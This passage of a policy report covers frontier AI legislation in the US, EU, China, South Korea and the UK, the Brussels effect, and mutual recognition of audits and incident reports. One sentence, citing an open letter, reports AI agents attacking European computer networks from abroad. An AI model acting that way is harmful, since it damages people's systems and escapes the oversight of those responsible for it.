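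In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models during tests and pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 16 September, ten members, including Obernolte, Trahan, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, urged House leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur". Their letter, described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), did not address state law.

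Democrats Beyer and Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require frameworks and incident reports, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wants her state, Utah, to be able to set its own safeguards, so support for state powers isn't confined to Democrats. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) contains only an outline, and Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the forthcoming text.

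By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, as Uuk reports from the Financial Times. The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires and must be reintroduced. The election makes a federal floor more likely, but Trump can veto one, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Axios has described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Each side can probably block the other's preferred version, which would leave the state laws in place.

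### How far other countries' rules reach

The EU's AI Act binds any developer that places a model on the European market. Under its preamble, such a developer should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trained the model, even if it scraped European newspapers from a data centre in Texas. For finished AI systems, the Act also covers some foreign companies that never sell in Europe, if people there use the output. For example, it could cover a firm in Ohio that runs hiring software on applications for a Berlin employer.

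China mainly regulates services offered to the public and focuses on the content they produce. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A service that can influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Providers are responsible for what their models generate, and that content must uphold "core socialist values". The measures exempt research and internal use if the Chinese public isn't served. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

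South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as California's, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Foreign companies with sales or user numbers above certain levels must appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which matters far less to a frontier developer than access to Korean customers. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

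The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators instead of a general AI statute. A government white paper of March 2023 asked them to apply five principles, including safety and transparency, within their own fields. A foreign developer that offers a chatbot to British users has to follow British data-protection law, but no British law requires it to publish a safety framework. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' consent, and although this testing has made British officials some of the best informed in the field, they have very little power to act on what they learn.

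### How a strict market changes practice elsewhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". It occurs when a market is too valuable for companies to leave and making separate versions of a product costs more than following that market's stricter rules everywhere.

Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in Europe and would spend €50 million complying with European rules. It could keep a separate European version of its model for another €150 million, or apply the European rules worldwide and lose €80 million elsewhere through later releases. The worldwide option costs €130 million in total and the separate version €200 million, so the developer would apply the European rules worldwide. If a separate version cost only another €20 million, it would apply them only in Europe. If it earned only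 €100 million in Europe, both options would, at the original costs, cost more than it earned there, and it would stay out of the European market.

A company is likely to comply with a duty worldwide when the duty concerns the model itself. It trains its main model once and protects the same weights for every customer, so better security or filtered training data benefits people everywhere. Labels and notices, by contrast, are easy to show only in the countries that require them. Published documents are available abroad, so an official in Seoul can read the framework that a company wrote for California.

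Legislatures also copy each other directly. Illinois and New York adopted California's thresholds, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had used the 10^26 threshold before any of the three states did. Copying makes compliance simpler for companies, but it also spreads mistakes, such as the narrow definition of an incident that New York took from California.

Companies sometimes withhold products. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next models that handle images and text in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. That summer Apple held back its iPhone AI features there, citing European competition law, and released them the following spring. Neither decision was mainly about the AI Act's safety duties, and both companies had an interest in making European rules look burdensome. Still, the decisions suggest that uncertainty about a rule can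 lead a company to withhold a product even when it could afford to comply.

Withholding a product from Europe protects Europeans from its faults when they use it, but not from an agent that breaks into their computers from abroad. According to the open letter summarised by Uuk, AI systems have attacked European networks in this way. Virkkunen is pursuing common rules on the Commission's behalf through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because such incidents are often international.

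### Accepting another country's audits and reports

Even without common rules, governments could accept one another's checks, which trade lawyers call mutual recognition. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. They signed an agreement in 1998, but the American regulator did not recognise the inspectors of every EU country for human medicines until 2019, because each side first had to confirm that the other's inspectors were good enough.

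For AI, the two sides would first have to assess the same thing. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, while the EU's Code calls for outside evaluators to test the model. A clean Illinois audit therefore can't replace the European evaluation, though evaluators could reuse some of its evidence. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would come closer to the European approach, since they would judge whether the safeguards are adequate. But European officials might hesitate to rely on these verifiers, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee.

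Each government would also need a way to check the other's auditors, a secure channel for confidential findings and the right to reject an audit it distrusts. Recognition of an audit would have to lapse when the model or the rules changed, or a company could keep using an audit of last year's model. The audit would also have to cover the same system sold in both markets, because an audit of the American version wouldn't help the AI Office much if the company sold a different one in Europe.

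Incident reports are a better place to start, because officials can accept a report without trusting somebody else's judgment about safety. SB 53 already lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. Governments could agree on a single form and accept a report made to any of them, as long as the broadest definition of an incident and the shortest deadline applied. A report of stolen model weights written for the EU would then also satisfy California, whereas under California's definition EU officials would not learn of the theft until somebody was hurt.

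The agreement would also have to require that each report be passed on to the country where the harm occurred. Otherwise nobody would have to send that country the shared form, and a government in Australia's position after the Medicare breach could still be left waiting for it.
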